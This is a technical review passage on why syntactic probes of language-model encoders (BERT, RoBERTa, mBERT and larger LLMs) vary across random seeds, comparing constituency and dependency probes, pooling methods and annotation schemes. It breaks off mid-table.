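A constituent-labelling probe has to turn a phrase of any length into a single vector. *A Cross-Task Analysis of Text Span Representations* (Toshniwal, Shi and colleagues, 2020) compared six ways of doing this on eight encoders, including two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa. Average pooling takes the mean of the word vectors. Attention pooling, which the original edge-probing study used, takes a weighted mean with learned weights. Max pooling keeps the highest value in each dimension, and the endpoint method joins the vectors of the first and last words. The other two also use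 only the first and last words.

Toshniwal and colleagues found that, with frozen encoders, average pooling scored more than 10 F1 points below the best method on constituent labelling. Attention pooling also did clearly worse than max pooling and the endpoint method. When they fine-tuned the encoders, average pooling trailed by less than 0.5 points. Fine-tuning may let an encoder learn to put the necessary information where pooling preserves it. Because a frozen encoder can't adapt in this way, the probe's score depends heavily on the pooling method.

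These differences are between methods rather than seeds, but they matter for seeds because attention pooling can behave very differently depending on what it learns. It computes each word's weight from a learned vector $v$. If $v$ is zero, all words have the same weight, which is average pooling. If $v$ is large, nearly all the weight can go to one word, such as the preposition at the start of a prepositional phrase.

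Toshniwal and colleagues started with $v$ at zero and found that learning it could make the probe worse. In mention detection, where the probe decides whether a span refers to an entity, attention pooling varied widely between encoders and did worse than plain averaging. A first look at the learned weights did not explain why. The paper does not compare seeds, but the result shows that training can lead attention pooling to a poor solution. If this happens in only some runs of a constituent probe, scores could differ between runs by several points.

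The published figures loosely fit this explanation. Samuel and colleagues, who saw large variation, used attention pooling. Zhou and colleagues, who reported a small deviation, used only the first token of each phrase, so their probe had nothing to pool. The two studies also differ in their encoders, labels and scores. A better test would be to train the same constituent probe with attention pooling and with the endpoint method, using many seeds for each.

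Long phrases may make pooling harder. Under average pooling, the preposition "to" contributes half of the vector for "to Houston" but only a sixth of the vector for "to the largest city in Texas". Long spans can also be difficult for probes that don't pool. In *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) trained encoders on artificial sentences from a probabilistic grammar. Their probes used the vectors of a span's first and last words to predict how likely the span was to be a phrase. The correlation between predicted and true probabilities fell from 0.88 for two-word spans to 0.51 for ten-word spans with a linear probe, and from 0.93 to 0.77 with a probe that had a hidden layer.

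This experiment supports the claim that long spans are harder to probe, but it does not measure whether their scores vary more between seeds. Length can also make probing easier. When Arps and colleagues probed for the smallest phrase containing two given words, accuracy was higher if the words were far apart, because the answer was then often a whole clause.

### Nested phrases, multiple labels and rare labels

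Nested phrases can have almost the same words but different labels. In "We booked a flight to Houston", the sentence (S) and its verb phrase (VP) differ only by the word "We". With average pooling, the difference between their vectors is

$$r_{S} - r_{VP} = \tfrac{1}{6}\left(e_{\text{We}} - r_{VP}\right)$$

In a 30-word sentence with a one-word subject, the factor is only 1/30. The probe must then separate S from VP using a small difference, and a slight change in its weights could affect many such pairs at once.

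The endpoint method avoids this problem because the two phrases begin with different words, but it makes other mistakes. On RoBERTa-large, Toshniwal and colleagues found that it recovered 15.7 percentage points fewer inverted sentences, such as "notes Huang frankly", than max pooling. The first and last words of these sentences often look like those of a verb phrase. The endpoint method recovered 6.1 points more subordinate clauses, which often begin with "that". The pooling method therefore affects which phrases a probe confuses. Overlapping phrases may also make the score less stable between seeds, but this is only an inference.

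Another possible cause is the way edge probing assigns labels. Tenney and colleagues allow each item to have any number of labels, including none, and their probe makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each label. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* describes constituent labelling more simply, as a choice of one label or "None".

The probe decides on each label separately, so the number of labels it predicts can change between runs. Suppose it gives "to Houston" a probability of 0.51 for PP and 0.48 for NP. With a threshold of 0.5, it predicts only PP. If retraining lowers the first probability to 0.49, the phrase gets no label, although PP is still the most likely one. If retraining instead raises the second to 0.51, the phrase gets both. With seven phrases and no other errors, a missing label gives an F1 of 92.3% and an extra label gives 93.3%. A run with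 slightly higher or lower probabilities overall can therefore score differently even if it ranks the labels in the same order. This effect follows from the labelling format, but no experiment has measured how large it is. Dependency labelling uses the same format, so the effect can't explain on its own why constituents would vary more.

Rare labels can have a large or a negligible effect, depending on how the study averages its scores. Toshniwal and colleagues' validation set has about 255,000 phrases. Suppose 100 of them have a certain label, and the probe identifies all 100 in one run and none in another. Micro-averaged recall changes by only 0.04 points, but a macro average over 30 labels changes by as much as 3.3 points.

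Zhou and colleagues used a macro average over 78 labels and still found a small standard deviation, so rare labels do not always make the average unstable. The scores for individual rare labels may still vary a good deal. If the scores for all 78 labels varied independently and by the same amount, a standard deviation of 0.25 points in the average would correspond to about 2.2 points for each label.

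Arps and colleagues oversampled rare labels in training. They set each label's share halfway between its natural frequency and an equal share, so each of the 28 labels made up at least 1.8% of the 100,000 training pairs. In their results for the seven most frequent labels, the probe still correctly labeled only 71 of the 119 word pairs whose smallest shared phrase was an adjective phrase (60%), compared with 92% of pairs whose smallest shared phrase was a sentence or clause. If another run corrected five of the wrong answers on adjective phrases, accuracy on those phrases would rise by 4 percentage points, but accuracy on all 16,041 pairs would rise by only 0.03 points.

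### Scores far from their ceiling

A lower score usually means that more items are uncertain and could change between runs. BERT-large scored 87.0 on constituents. If F1 behaves roughly like accuracy, the binomial formula gives a standard deviation about 1.5 times as large at 87% as at 95%, for test sets of equal size.

However, the constituent test set is very large. With 191,000 phrases and independent errors, the standard deviation due to uncertain items is at most

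$$\sqrt{\frac{0.87 \times 0.13}{191{,}000}} \approx 0.0008$$

or 0.08 points. If two runs on this test set differ by a full point, thousands of borderline phrases can't simply have changed at random. Many phrases must have changed in the same direction, for a common reason. A different solution for attention pooling would be such a reason, because it affects every phrase of more than one token.

Different stopping times may also make scores vary between runs. Toshniwal and colleagues kept the original edge-probing rule, which stops a run after 20,000 training steps without improvement. At 64 phrases per step, that covers about two thirds of the training phrases, so a run can stop before it has seen all the data since its last improvement, and the order of the data may affect when it stops. Toshniwal and colleagues also found that a learning rate five times the original improved the scores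 noticeably, so probes trained with the original settings may have stopped short of their best. Neither finding shows how much stopping times affect the spread.

### One attachment, three phrases

In constituency parsing, one wrong decision can change several phrases. In "He said that she left on Monday", the phrase "on Monday" can give the time of leaving or the time of speaking. The table lists the phrases that differ between the two readings.

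| Phrase | "on Monday" attached to "left" | "on Monday" attached to "said" |
|---|---|---|
| Subordinate clause (SBAR) | that she left on Monday | that she left |
| Inner sentence (S) | she left on Monday | she left |
| Inner verb phrase (VP) | left on Monday | left |

If the correct tree attaches "on Monday" to "left" and the probe attaches it to "said", six of nine phrases match and F1 is 66.7%. In the dependency tree, only the head of "Monday" changes. Six of seven words still have the right head and label, so UAS and LAS are both 85.7%.

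Suppose a test set has 100 such sentences, and in 20 of them the probe is so uncertain that each new run attaches the phrase at random. The number of wrong attachments then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20 \times 0.25} = 2.24$. Each wrong attachment makes three of 900 phrases wrong, or one of 700 words, so the standard deviation is 0.75 points for F1 and 0.32 for UAS.

The ratio depends on the sentence. Attaching "to Houston" to "booked" instead of "flight" lowers F1 to 92.3% and UAS to 83.3%, so the constituency score falls less. Constituency parsing is more sensitive only if several phrases lie between the two possible attachments, as they do when one clause contains another. No one has measured how often this happens in real test sets or how much of the spread it causes.

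Attachment errors cannot explain any spread in edge probing, including the variation that Samuel and colleagues describe, because the probe receives the correct spans.

### Reconstructing trees with linear probes

Arps and colleagues' linear probes rebuild a tree from the label and relative depth of the smallest phrase containing each pair of neighbouring words, so one wrong depth can change several phrases. For "left" and "on", that phrase is a verb phrase in both readings of the sentence, so only the depth differs. The verb phrase is one level below the smallest phrase containing "she" and "left" in the correct tree, and two levels above it in the other. If the depth classifier predicts −2 instead of +1, "on Monday" is no longer part of the subordinate clause or the inner sentence, and the phrase "left on Monday" disappears.

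Despite this sensitivity, the trees from the two runs on RoBERTa agreed at 96.3 F1. Trees from RoBERTa and BERT agreed at only 82.8, and those from RoBERTa and XLNet, another 2019 encoder, at 81.8. Changing the encoder therefore affected far more phrases than repeating the run. The probes were linear and had a penalty on large weights, which tends to make results more stable. With only two runs, though, the 96.3 is a rough estimate of how closely repeated runs usually agree.

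The same study included two simpler tasks. In chunking, a linear probe predicts whether a word begins, continues or ends the smallest phrase around it, or forms a phrase alone. Its accuracy on RoBERTa was 95.9%, or 90.7% when it also predicted the phrase's label. In the other task, the probe predicts the label of the smallest phrase containing two given words, which need not be neighbours. The researchers tested several ways of combining the two word vectors for this task.

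| Input to the probe | Accuracy on RoBERTa |
|---|---|
| Both vectors, joined end to end | 84.4% |
| Both vectors, keeping the value furthest from zero in each dimension | 69.3% |
| Left word only | 66.5% |
| Both vectors, averaged | 63.9% |
| Right word only | 40.8% |

Averaging the two words' vectors was worse than using only the left word's vector. An average loses the word order, and positive and negative values cancel out. Joining the vectors keeps everything but doubles the input size, which might have made it easier for the probe to memorise the training data. A control task with random labels ruled this out, because accuracy on the random labels was slightly lower with joined vectors (24.5%) than with averaged ones (27.0%). The 20-point gap between joining and averaging is systematic, so it would appear as a large disagreement between two studies that combined their vectors differently,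 not as spread between seeds.

A constituency probe might also rely on the meaning of words instead of their grammar. To test this, Arps and colleagues replaced a third or two thirds of the words with others from the same grammatical context. Each replacement had the same part of speech, the same relation to its head and the same kinds of dependents as the original. For example, "61 years old, will join the board" became "5,400 years old, shall join the board". (The paper's abstract describes the replaced units as constituents, but the method replaces single words.)

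When two thirds of the words were replaced in both training and test data, the F1 for full trees fell from 82.6 to 72.8 on RoBERTa and from 51.4 to 44.7 on a randomised BERT. RoBERTa's advantage shrank only from 31 points to 28, so most of what the probe gained from pretraining did not depend on sensible combinations of words. Some of the loss may also come from replacements that made the sentences ungrammatical.

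Another result suggests why linear constituency probes might be fairly stable. For chunking, a probe that used only 20 to 30% of RoBERTa's neurons matched the accuracy of one that used all of them, and the choice of neurons made little difference. If the information is so widely distributed, two runs can arrive at different weights and still score about the same.

Zhao and colleagues' results hint that adding a hidden layer to a constituency probe makes it less stable. They trained one probe on each layer of the model to predict the relative depth of neighbouring word pairs. From layer 3 upwards, the linear probe's accuracy stayed between 79.6% and 80.3%, and changed by at most 0.4 points from one layer to the next. The accuracy of a probe with 16 hidden units ranged from 77.6% to 81.5%, with jumps of up to 2.7 points between neighbouring layers. Neighbouring layers usually contain similar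 information, so some of these jumps may be noise from training the probe. Confirming this would require repeated runs on each layer.

### Parsing without a trained probe

A method with no trained probe has no probe seed, so it removes this source of spread completely. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, derived trees directly from BERT in this way. To measure how much one word affects another, they hide word $x_i$ behind a mask and record BERT's vector at that position. They then hide $x_j$ as well and record the vector again. The impact of $x_j$ on $x_i$ is the distance between the two vectors:

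$$f(x_i, x_j) = d\left(H(x \setminus \{x_i\})_i,\; H(x \setminus \{x_i, x_j\})_i\right)$$

Words in the same phrase should have a large impact on each other, so the constituency parser splits the sentence where average impact is high within the parts and low between them. It then splits each part the same way until only single words remain.

The standard baseline is a right-branching tree, which always splits off the first word. It needs no language model, but it fits English fairly well because English phrases often start with a short element followed by a longer one. In a reappraisal, *Using Roark-Hollingshead Distance to Probe BERT's Syntactic Competence*, Niu, Lu and colleagues (2022) ran the same parser on random vectors and on distances calculated from the correct trees. The table shows the unlabelled F1 scores on two parts of the Penn Treebank.

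| Source of the tree | Short sentences | Standard test section |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's impact scores | 58.0 | 42.1 |
| Right-branching tree | 56.7 | 39.8 |
| Random vectors | 51.6 | 29.7 |
| Distances from the correct tree | 67.0 | 50.1 |

BERT scored only 1.3 and 2.3 points higher than the right-branching tree. Its trees also resembled right-branching trees (78.6 and 56.1 F1) more than they resembled the correct ones. On the standard test section, Wu and colleagues' parser found 44.6% of noun phrases, against 25.0% for the baseline, but 47.0% of verb phrases, against 71.8%. Niu and colleagues also found only weak, positive correlations between the impact of neighbouring words and their distance in the constituency tree. The correlations would have been strongly negative if words in the same phrase affected each other most.

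The reappraisal weakens the claim that BERT's impact scores reveal constituency trees, but it does not show that BERT lacks constituency information. Even with distances from the correct trees, the parser reached only 67.0 and 50.1, so the parsing algorithm itself lowers scores considerably. BERT also scored well above random vectors, especially on the standard test section.

The method gives the same trees every time for a given BERT checkpoint. The lead of 1.3 points is therefore repeatable, but it may not be typical of BERT, because another pretraining seed could change the impact scores. Linear probes on the same type of encoder scored far higher on complete trees (80.4 labelled F1 for BERT), but they learned from correct trees, and the two scores are not directly comparable.

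### The seed lottery in grammar learning

The widest published spread for constituency trees comes from grammar induction, in which a model learns to find phrases without training on correct trees. Kemal and Lieck (2026), in *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction*, trained a model that repeatedly merges neighbouring words until the sentence is a single vector, then reconstructs the sentence from that vector. They expected merging along phrase boundaries to be the most efficient way to compress a sentence.

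The sentences came from an artificial grammar with 19 words and were two to eight words long. The researchers trained four groups of 24 models on the same data, changing only the seed. Parse validity, the share of new sentences for which the grammar allows the model's tree, ranged from 0.01 to 1.00. The group medians were between 0.24 and 0.55, while right-branching trees scored 0.42. Some models had learned the grammar perfectly, but many did no better than this baseline.

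Kemal and Lieck attribute the spread to the training objective, which sums scores over all possible trees and can therefore have many local minima, each favouring different structures. This cannot be the whole explanation, because DIORA, an earlier grammar-induction method that also considers all possible trees, varied by only about ±0.5 F1 between seeds on newspaper text, according to the same paper. DIORA predicts each word from its context, while the newer model has to reconstruct a whole sentence from one vector. Kemal and Lieck suspect that this bottleneck causes the instability, but they have not tested it.

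They reduced the spread by combining models. From each group of 24, they kept the eight whose trees agreed most often with the others' and combined their trees phrase by phrase. For each of seven groups, three of which used newly drawn sentences, a new model trained on the combined trees reached a parse validity between 0.84 and 0.99. Combining phrases worked better than voting on whole trees because good models often produced different trees that shared most of their phrases.

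In the artificial grammar, 63% of word sequences have more than one correct tree, much as "He said that she left on Monday" has two. The final models produced a valid tree for 93% of sentences on average, but matched the tree recorded in the data for only 49%. A constituency parser scored against a single reference tree can therefore lose points for producing another valid tree. If two runs produce different valid trees, their scores can differ even though both have learned the grammar.

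The range from 0.01 to 1.00 is not an estimate of how much a probe would vary. A probe works with frozen vectors and trains on correct trees, so it does not have to learn the vectors and discover the phrases at the same time. DIORA's small spread also shows that constituency trees can be stable even when a model has to discover them by itself.

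## What makes dependency probes steadier, and where they still vary

The evidence for stability is better for dependency probes than for constituency probes. With a fixed encoder, the published standard deviations between probe seeds are all below half a point, but they can reach several points when researchers pretrain the encoder again. The steadiness comes partly from how a dependency tree divides a sentence into items and partly from the probes, most of which are small and linear.

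### One head per word

One wrong head changes one dependency, whereas attaching "on Monday" to the wrong verb in "He said that she left on Monday" changes three phrases in a constituency parse. A dependency probe also makes the same number of predictions in every run, because each word has one head. A constituency probe may predict more phrases in one run than in the next, which changes its precision and recall.

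Dependency probes also need little pooling, a suspected cause of the spread in constituency scores. If the encoder splits a word into pieces, the probes in this section average the pieces' vectors, so they have no pooling weights to learn.

An error stays confined to one word only if the probe predicts each word's head independently. Some probes instead build the tree from distances between words, and a change in one distance can give two or more words the wrong head.

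### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning's structural probe learns its matrix $B$ from every pair of words in a sentence. For a sentence of $N$ words, training minimises the average error in the predicted distances:

$$\mathcal{L}(B) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\,d_T(w_i,w_j) - \lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2\,\Big|$$

Here $d_T$ is the distance in the correct tree. Every pair of words in a sentence provides a target, so even a small treebank contains a lot of training data. The English Web Treebank has about 205,000 training words in 12,543 sentences, which gives at least 1.5 million pairs. If $B$ turns 768 numbers into 128, it has about 98,000 entries to learn. The pairs are closely related, so they provide less information than 1.5 million independent examples would, but the probe still has little capacity to memorise them.

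Two runs can end with different matrices and still predict the same trees. If $R$ is a rotation, then $RB$ gives exactly the same distances as $B$, because rotating all the vectors does not change how far apart they are. What matters is the product $M = B^TB$, since

$$\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2 = (h_i-h_j)^T M\,(h_i-h_j)$$

The loss is convex in $M$, which would guarantee a single lowest value if $M$ could be any matrix of this form. In practice, researchers limit $B$ to 64 or 128 rows, which rules out most values of $M$ and removes the guarantee. The structural probe therefore lacks the theoretical stability of penalized logistic regression.

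The minimum spanning tree adds some stability because it depends only on the order of the distances. If a new run changes the distances but not their order, the tree stays the same. If two consecutive distances in that order swap places, at most one link changes.

One changed link can still give two words the wrong head. Suppose that in "We booked a flight to Houston" the probe replaces the link between "flight" and "Houston" with one between "flight" and "to". Four of the five links are correct, so UUAS is 80%. But once the links have directions, "to" depends on "flight" instead of "Houston", and "Houston" depends on "to" instead of "flight". Only four of the six words have the right head, so UAS is 67%.

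### Adding direction and labels

The structural probe does not predict which of two linked words is the head. DirProbe, an earlier extension, learns a second matrix that predicts each word's depth in the tree, and lets links run only from shallower words to deeper ones. *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* replaced this second matrix with a linear classifier that predicts each word's relation label. The resulting probe, DepProbe, builds a tree as follows:

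1. It makes the word with the highest probability of the label "root" the root of the tree.
2. It finds the smallest distance between a word already in the tree and a word outside it, and links the two. The word already in the tree is the head.
3. It gives the new word its most probable label other than "root".
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the tree contains every word.

In the example, DepProbe would start with "booked", attach "We" and "flight", and then work outwards to "a", "Houston" and "to". It would produce the same links from any starting word unless some distances were equal, so the choice of root affects only their direction.

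A wrong root therefore does limited damage. If DepProbe starts from "flight" instead of "booked", all five links are still correct and UUAS is 100%. Only "booked" and "flight" have the wrong head, so UAS is 67%. In general, a root that is $k$ links away from the correct one gives $k+1$ words the wrong head. In a long sentence this is a small share of the words, but UUAS does not capture this source of variation.

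DepProbe has fewer trainable parameters than DirProbe but produces more complete output. The figures below are for mBERT, the multilingual version of BERT.

| Method | Output | Trained numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Structural probe, 128 rows | Links | 98,000 |
| DirProbe | Links and directions | 197,000 |
| DepProbe | Links, directions and labels | 127,000 |
| Full parser, with fine-tuned encoder | Links, directions and labels | 183 million |

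Over 13 languages, DirProbe's average UAS was 3 points higher than DepProbe's, which the study attributes to DirProbe's more complex method of building the tree. The scores of two dependency probes can therefore differ by more than seed variation would explain, even on the same encoder and treebanks.

The same study trained each probe from three random initialisations. On English development data, the structural part reached a UUAS of 78 and the label classifier reached an accuracy of 86%, each with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points.

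### The biaffine probe

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, used a more powerful design, adapted from a standard dependency parser. The original parser contains a recurrent network that reads the whole sentence. Pimentel and colleagues removed it, so that information about context has to come from the encoder. Their probe passes each word's vector through two small networks, one for the word's role as a head and one for its role as a dependent. It then scores every possible pair:

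$$l_{ij} = f_{\text{head}}(h_i)^T\, W\, f_{\text{dep}}(h_j), \qquad P(\text{head of } j = i) = \frac{e^{l_{ij}}}{\sum_{i'} e^{l_{i'j}}}$$

The probe computes a separate softmax for each word. If the probabilities for the head of "to" become more spread out, the probabilities for the head of "Houston" do not change, so errors are more local than in a spanning tree.

Training is less predictable, though. The two networks can have up to five hidden layers, and their outputs are multiplied together through $W$, so the loss is not convex. Zhou and Srikumar's networks with two hidden layers varied by about 3 points over ten runs on a different task, and a biaffine probe could vary in the same way. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 different configurations per encoder instead of repeating one, so their experiment does not measure run-to-run variance.

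### Three probe seeds in five languages

The pilot study in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* is the most detailed seed test of a dependency probe. It ran DepProbe on mBERT with three probe seeds and five resampled test sets per language, and also tested each probe on the original sentences. The resampled sentences are nonsensical but keep the original tree, because each new content word comes from the same syntactic context elsewhere in the treebank.

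The table gives the standard deviations in percentage points, with the smallest treebank first. Each language has three scores on the original data, from runs that differ only in the probe seed, and 15 on the nonsensical data, where the sampled words also differ.

| Language | Training words | Labels, original | UAS, original | UAS, nonsensical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 205,000 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
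| Arabic | 224,000 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| French | 355,000 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Russian | 1,206,000 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| German | 2,754,000 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The largest figure is 0.35 points, for English UAS on nonsensical data. On the original data, scores varied least for the two languages with more than a million training words. More training data may make a probe steadier, but larger treebanks usually have larger test sets too, which would also reduce variation. In French and Russian, the sampled words seem to have added more variance than the probe seed did.

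Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval around the English figure of 0.31 extends from about 0.16 to 1.9. Pooling the variances of all five languages on the original data gives a more informative estimate of about 0.2 points, so a true standard deviation of several points would be very unlikely for this probe and encoder.

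The seed test's average UAS for English was 73.0, compared with 74.2 in the study's main experiment, a difference of almost four standard deviations. For Arabic labels, the averages were 84.6 in the seed test and 82.8 in the main experiment. Something other than the probe seed must have differed between the two experiments, and it changed the scores more than the seed did.

Differences between conditions within each experiment were much more repeatable than the raw scores. Nonsensical words lowered English UAS by 3.8 points in the main experiment and by 3.6 in the seed test. In all five languages, the two estimates of this drop agreed to within about 0.2 points, although the UAS scores differed by up to 1.2. A difference between two conditions with the same setup is therefore more reliable than a single dependency score from one paper.

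### When the encoder changes too

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) found much larger deviations in their study of word order, *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*. They pretrained RoBERTa on ordinary text and on several scrambled versions, with three seeds for each, and trained biaffine probes on every encoder. The table shows the average UAS and standard deviation over the three pretraining seeds for four of the six versions.

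| Pretraining text | Web Treebank, network | Web Treebank, linear | Penn Treebank, network | Penn Treebank, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences | 80.4 ± 0.9 | 66.3 ± 1.6 | 87.0 ± 1.5 | 66.5 ± 2.8 |
| Chunks of four words, shuffled | 78.0 ± 2.1 | 65.6 ± 2.0 | 85.6 ± 1.1 | 66.5 ± 2.0 |
| Single words, shuffled | 69.3 ± 6.0 | 56.2 ± 5.1 | 79.4 ± 1.0 | 57.2 ± 2.8 |
| Words drawn at random | 74.2 ± 0.9 | 65.7 ± 7.4 | 80.1 ± 0.8 | 57.3 ± 1.4 |

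Across all versions, the standard deviations ranged from 0.55 to 7.35 points. Even for ordinary text, the smallest was 0.85, more than twice the largest in the DepProbe test.

Some of these scores overlap too much to rank the encoders. On the Web Treebank, the linear probe scored 66.3 for ordinary text and 65.7 for words drawn at random by frequency, which contain no information about word order or about which words occur together. The second score had a standard deviation of 7.4 points over three seeds, so its average could easily be several points off. The probe with hidden layers separated these two encoders by 6 points on one treebank and 7 on the other, with much smaller standard deviations.

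The spread may come from the probes as well as the pretraining seed. For each encoder, Sinha and colleagues tried 50 random probe configurations and kept the one that did best on development data. The chosen probes could therefore differ in depth, width, dropout and starting weights. The experiment shows that repeating the whole study can produce very different dependency scores, but not how much of the variation comes from the encoder and how much from the probe.

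A stronger parser does not solve the problem. When Sinha and colleagues put a state-of-the-art dependency parser on top of the encoders, unlabeled attachment score (UAS) did not differ between them. A parser that can learn most of the task by itself depends less on the encoder, so its scores can be steady but uninformative about the encoder.

### Labelling links is easier than finding them

An easy task can make scores steady in the same uninformative way. Pimentel and colleagues showed how easy dependency labelling is by building a lookup table from the training data. For each pair of words, the table returns their most frequent label. If the pair is new, it returns the dependent's most frequent label, or the head's if the dependent is also new. Without a language model, this method correctly labelled 68% of links in English and between 58% and 67% in Basque, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish.

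They then compared labelling with parsing, using a measure that accounts for how much a probe can memorise. For each configuration, they trained one probe on the real data and another on shuffled labels, or shuffled heads for parsing. The second probe's accuracy on its shuffled training data measures its capacity to memorise. A configuration is Pareto optimal if no other is both more accurate on the real task and less able to memorise. The Pareto hypervolume is the area under the curve formed by the Pareto optimal configurations. It is higher when even simple probes do well.

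The table compares BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that carry no context. BERT here means mBERT in every language, including English.

| Language | Labelling: BERT | Labelling: fastText | Parsing: BERT | Parsing: fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| English | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Finnish | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Marathi | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
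| Turkish | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

In Finnish, BERT's lead over fastText grows from 0.02 to 0.13 when the probe has to find the links. It also grows clearly in Basque and English but hardly in Turkish, and in Marathi fastText is slightly ahead. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use full parsing to study syntax, because much of what context adds doesn't show up in labelling.

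Parsing was less useful for comparing encoders that all use context. In English, BERT and ALBERT, a smaller relative, both had a hypervolume of 0.57, and RoBERTa had 0.54. Parsing also did not separate fastText (0.40) from random word vectors (0.39), although labelling did (0.69 and 0.61). The study therefore supports parsing as a test of whether an encoder uses context, but not as a better way to rank encoders in general.

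The multilingual study of DepProbe found a similar pattern with a different baseline. In German, mBERT scored 18 points higher than its own context-free word vectors on labels and 35 points higher on heads. The gap was larger for heads in all five languages. On the original test sets, labels also varied less between seeds than heads did in every language, with a standard deviation of at most 0.13 points. Researchers therefore learn less about what context contributes from the label score, even though it is steadier. Heads are clearly the better choice here, because a standard deviation of 0.31 points is tiny compared with a gap of 20 points or more.

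### Long and deep links

A probe whose results vary little between runs can still make systematic errors. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) trained structural and Polar probes on one layer each of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, and found that accuracy fell as two linked words stood further apart in the sentence and as the head lay deeper in the tree. For heads ten levels deep, the trained probes did no better than distances between the model's unprocessed vectors.

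Distance and depth often increase together in natural text, so the researchers also generated sentences that vary one at a time. To increase distance, they added adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". Three intervening words lowered accuracy on the subject-verb link by about 40 percentage points. In sentences with clauses nested in the middle, such as "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the probes did better on the innermost subject and verb than on the outer ones. The innermost pair is the deepest but the closest together, so distance mattered more than depth.

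Nouns next to the verb caused further errors. In a sentence like "The mouse by the cat moves", the Polar Probe often linked "moves" to "cat" instead of, or as well as, "mouse". It made more mistakes when both nouns were singular or both were plural, and also when the verb had the wrong form for its subject. Word predictability had little effect.

The study suggests several causes. Most links in the training data join neighbouring words, so a probe can learn to favour short distances. The encoder might also store syntax in a non-linear form that a linear probe distorts, or fail to represent some long links at all. The first two causes lie in the probe and its data and would affect every run in much the same way, so averaging over seeds would not remove their effects.

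Accuracy also depends on the direction of a link. A decoder-only model produces each word's vector before it reads the words that follow, which should make it hard to link a word to a later head. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* offers this as a reason why mGPT, a multilingual decoder, scored only 58.9 UAS on English, compared with 74.2 for mBERT, which reads in both directions. The detailed English results fit this explanation poorly. mGPT found 58.7% of heads that came before their dependents and 54.3% of those that came after, a much smaller gap than mBERT's 78.0% and 65.8%.

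### Scores for individual relations

An average over all links can hide large differences between relations. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) calculated, for each relation, the share of links that a structural probe recovers. They tested BERT, GPT-2 and three later models with up to 6 billion parameters.

Fixed expressions and passive auxiliaries, such as "was" in "was sold", were among the easiest relations for BERT-base. Links between two clauses were among the hardest, such as the one between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". The probe did far worse on adverbial clauses like this one than on passive auxiliaries. Frequency did not explain the difference, since the development data contained 293 of these clauses and 286 passive auxiliaries.

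Two properties of a relation predicted most of the variation. One was the distance between the linked words, and the other was the diversity of the heads. To measure diversity, Vigneaux and colleagues used a version of entropy that takes similar words into account:

$$H(r) = -\sum_x p_r(x)\,\log_2 \sum_y Z_{xy}\,p_r(y)$$

Here $p_r(x)$ is how often word $x$ is the head in relation $r$, and $Z_{xy}$ is the similarity between the vectors of words $x$ and $y$, from 0 to 1. Suppose a relation has four equally frequent heads. If the similarity between every two different heads is 0, the entropy is 2 bits, the same as the ordinary Shannon entropy. If their vectors all point in the same direction, the entropy is 0, because the relation effectively has only one kind of head.

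For BERT-base, a regression on distance and diversity explained 74% of the variance in scores between relations, with each relation weighted by its number of links. With the other predictors held constant, scores were about 17 points lower for each doubling of the typical distance and about 8 points lower for each extra bit of head diversity. Relations that connect many kinds of words are therefore harder for a probe to recover, which suggests that the encoder does not represent them in a fully abstract way.

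These per-relation scores may vary between runs much more than the overall UUAS does. The development data has 3,783 links from a word to a preposition but only 18 indirect objects, so one changed link moves the score for indirect objects by 5.6 points. Vigneaux and colleagues trained only one probe at each point they examined in each model, and they list as a limitation that they did not test stability across training runs. The seed is unlikely to explain the broad pattern, which appeared in all five models, but it could explain the exact rank of a rare relation.

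### The annotation scheme

Even a perfectly repeatable dependency score depends on how the annotation scheme links words. Universal Dependencies makes the noun the head of "to Houston". The older Stanford scheme, which Vigneaux and colleagues used, makes the preposition the head, so two of the six words in "We booked a flight to Houston" have different heads under the two schemes.

| Scheme | Head of "to" | Head of "Houston" | Average distance between linked words |
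|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Dependencies | Houston | flight | 1.4 |
| Stanford | flight | to | 1.2 |

The Stanford tree replaces the link from "flight" to "Houston" with a shorter one from "flight" to "to". Since probes recover short links better, a structural probe may score higher on Stanford trees even if the encoder represents both analyses equally well.

Studies also treat punctuation differently. *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* counts it, while most earlier probing studies left it out. Such choices can create misleading differences between old and new models. Vigneaux and colleagues report a UUAS of 77.6 for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on newspaper text with Stanford trees. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, report peak scores between 56 and 67 for 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, on web text with Universal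 Dependencies. Both the text and the scheme changed, so these figures do not show that the newer models encode less syntax.

Chen and Chin also tested whether encoders represent distinctions that Universal Dependencies leaves out. They trained structural probes in the usual way on models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen families, and measured the distance between the subject and verb of an embedded clause. In all three types of sentence below, the annotation puts the two words one link apart. The last column gives the range, across the 13 models, of the median change in probe distance relative to the first type.

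| Sentence | Words compared | Change in probe distance |
|---|---|---|
| What did she see him eat? | him, eat | (baseline) |
| What did she expect him to eat? | him, eat | +0.08 to +0.31 |
| What did she think he ate? | he, ate | −0.29 to −0.10 |

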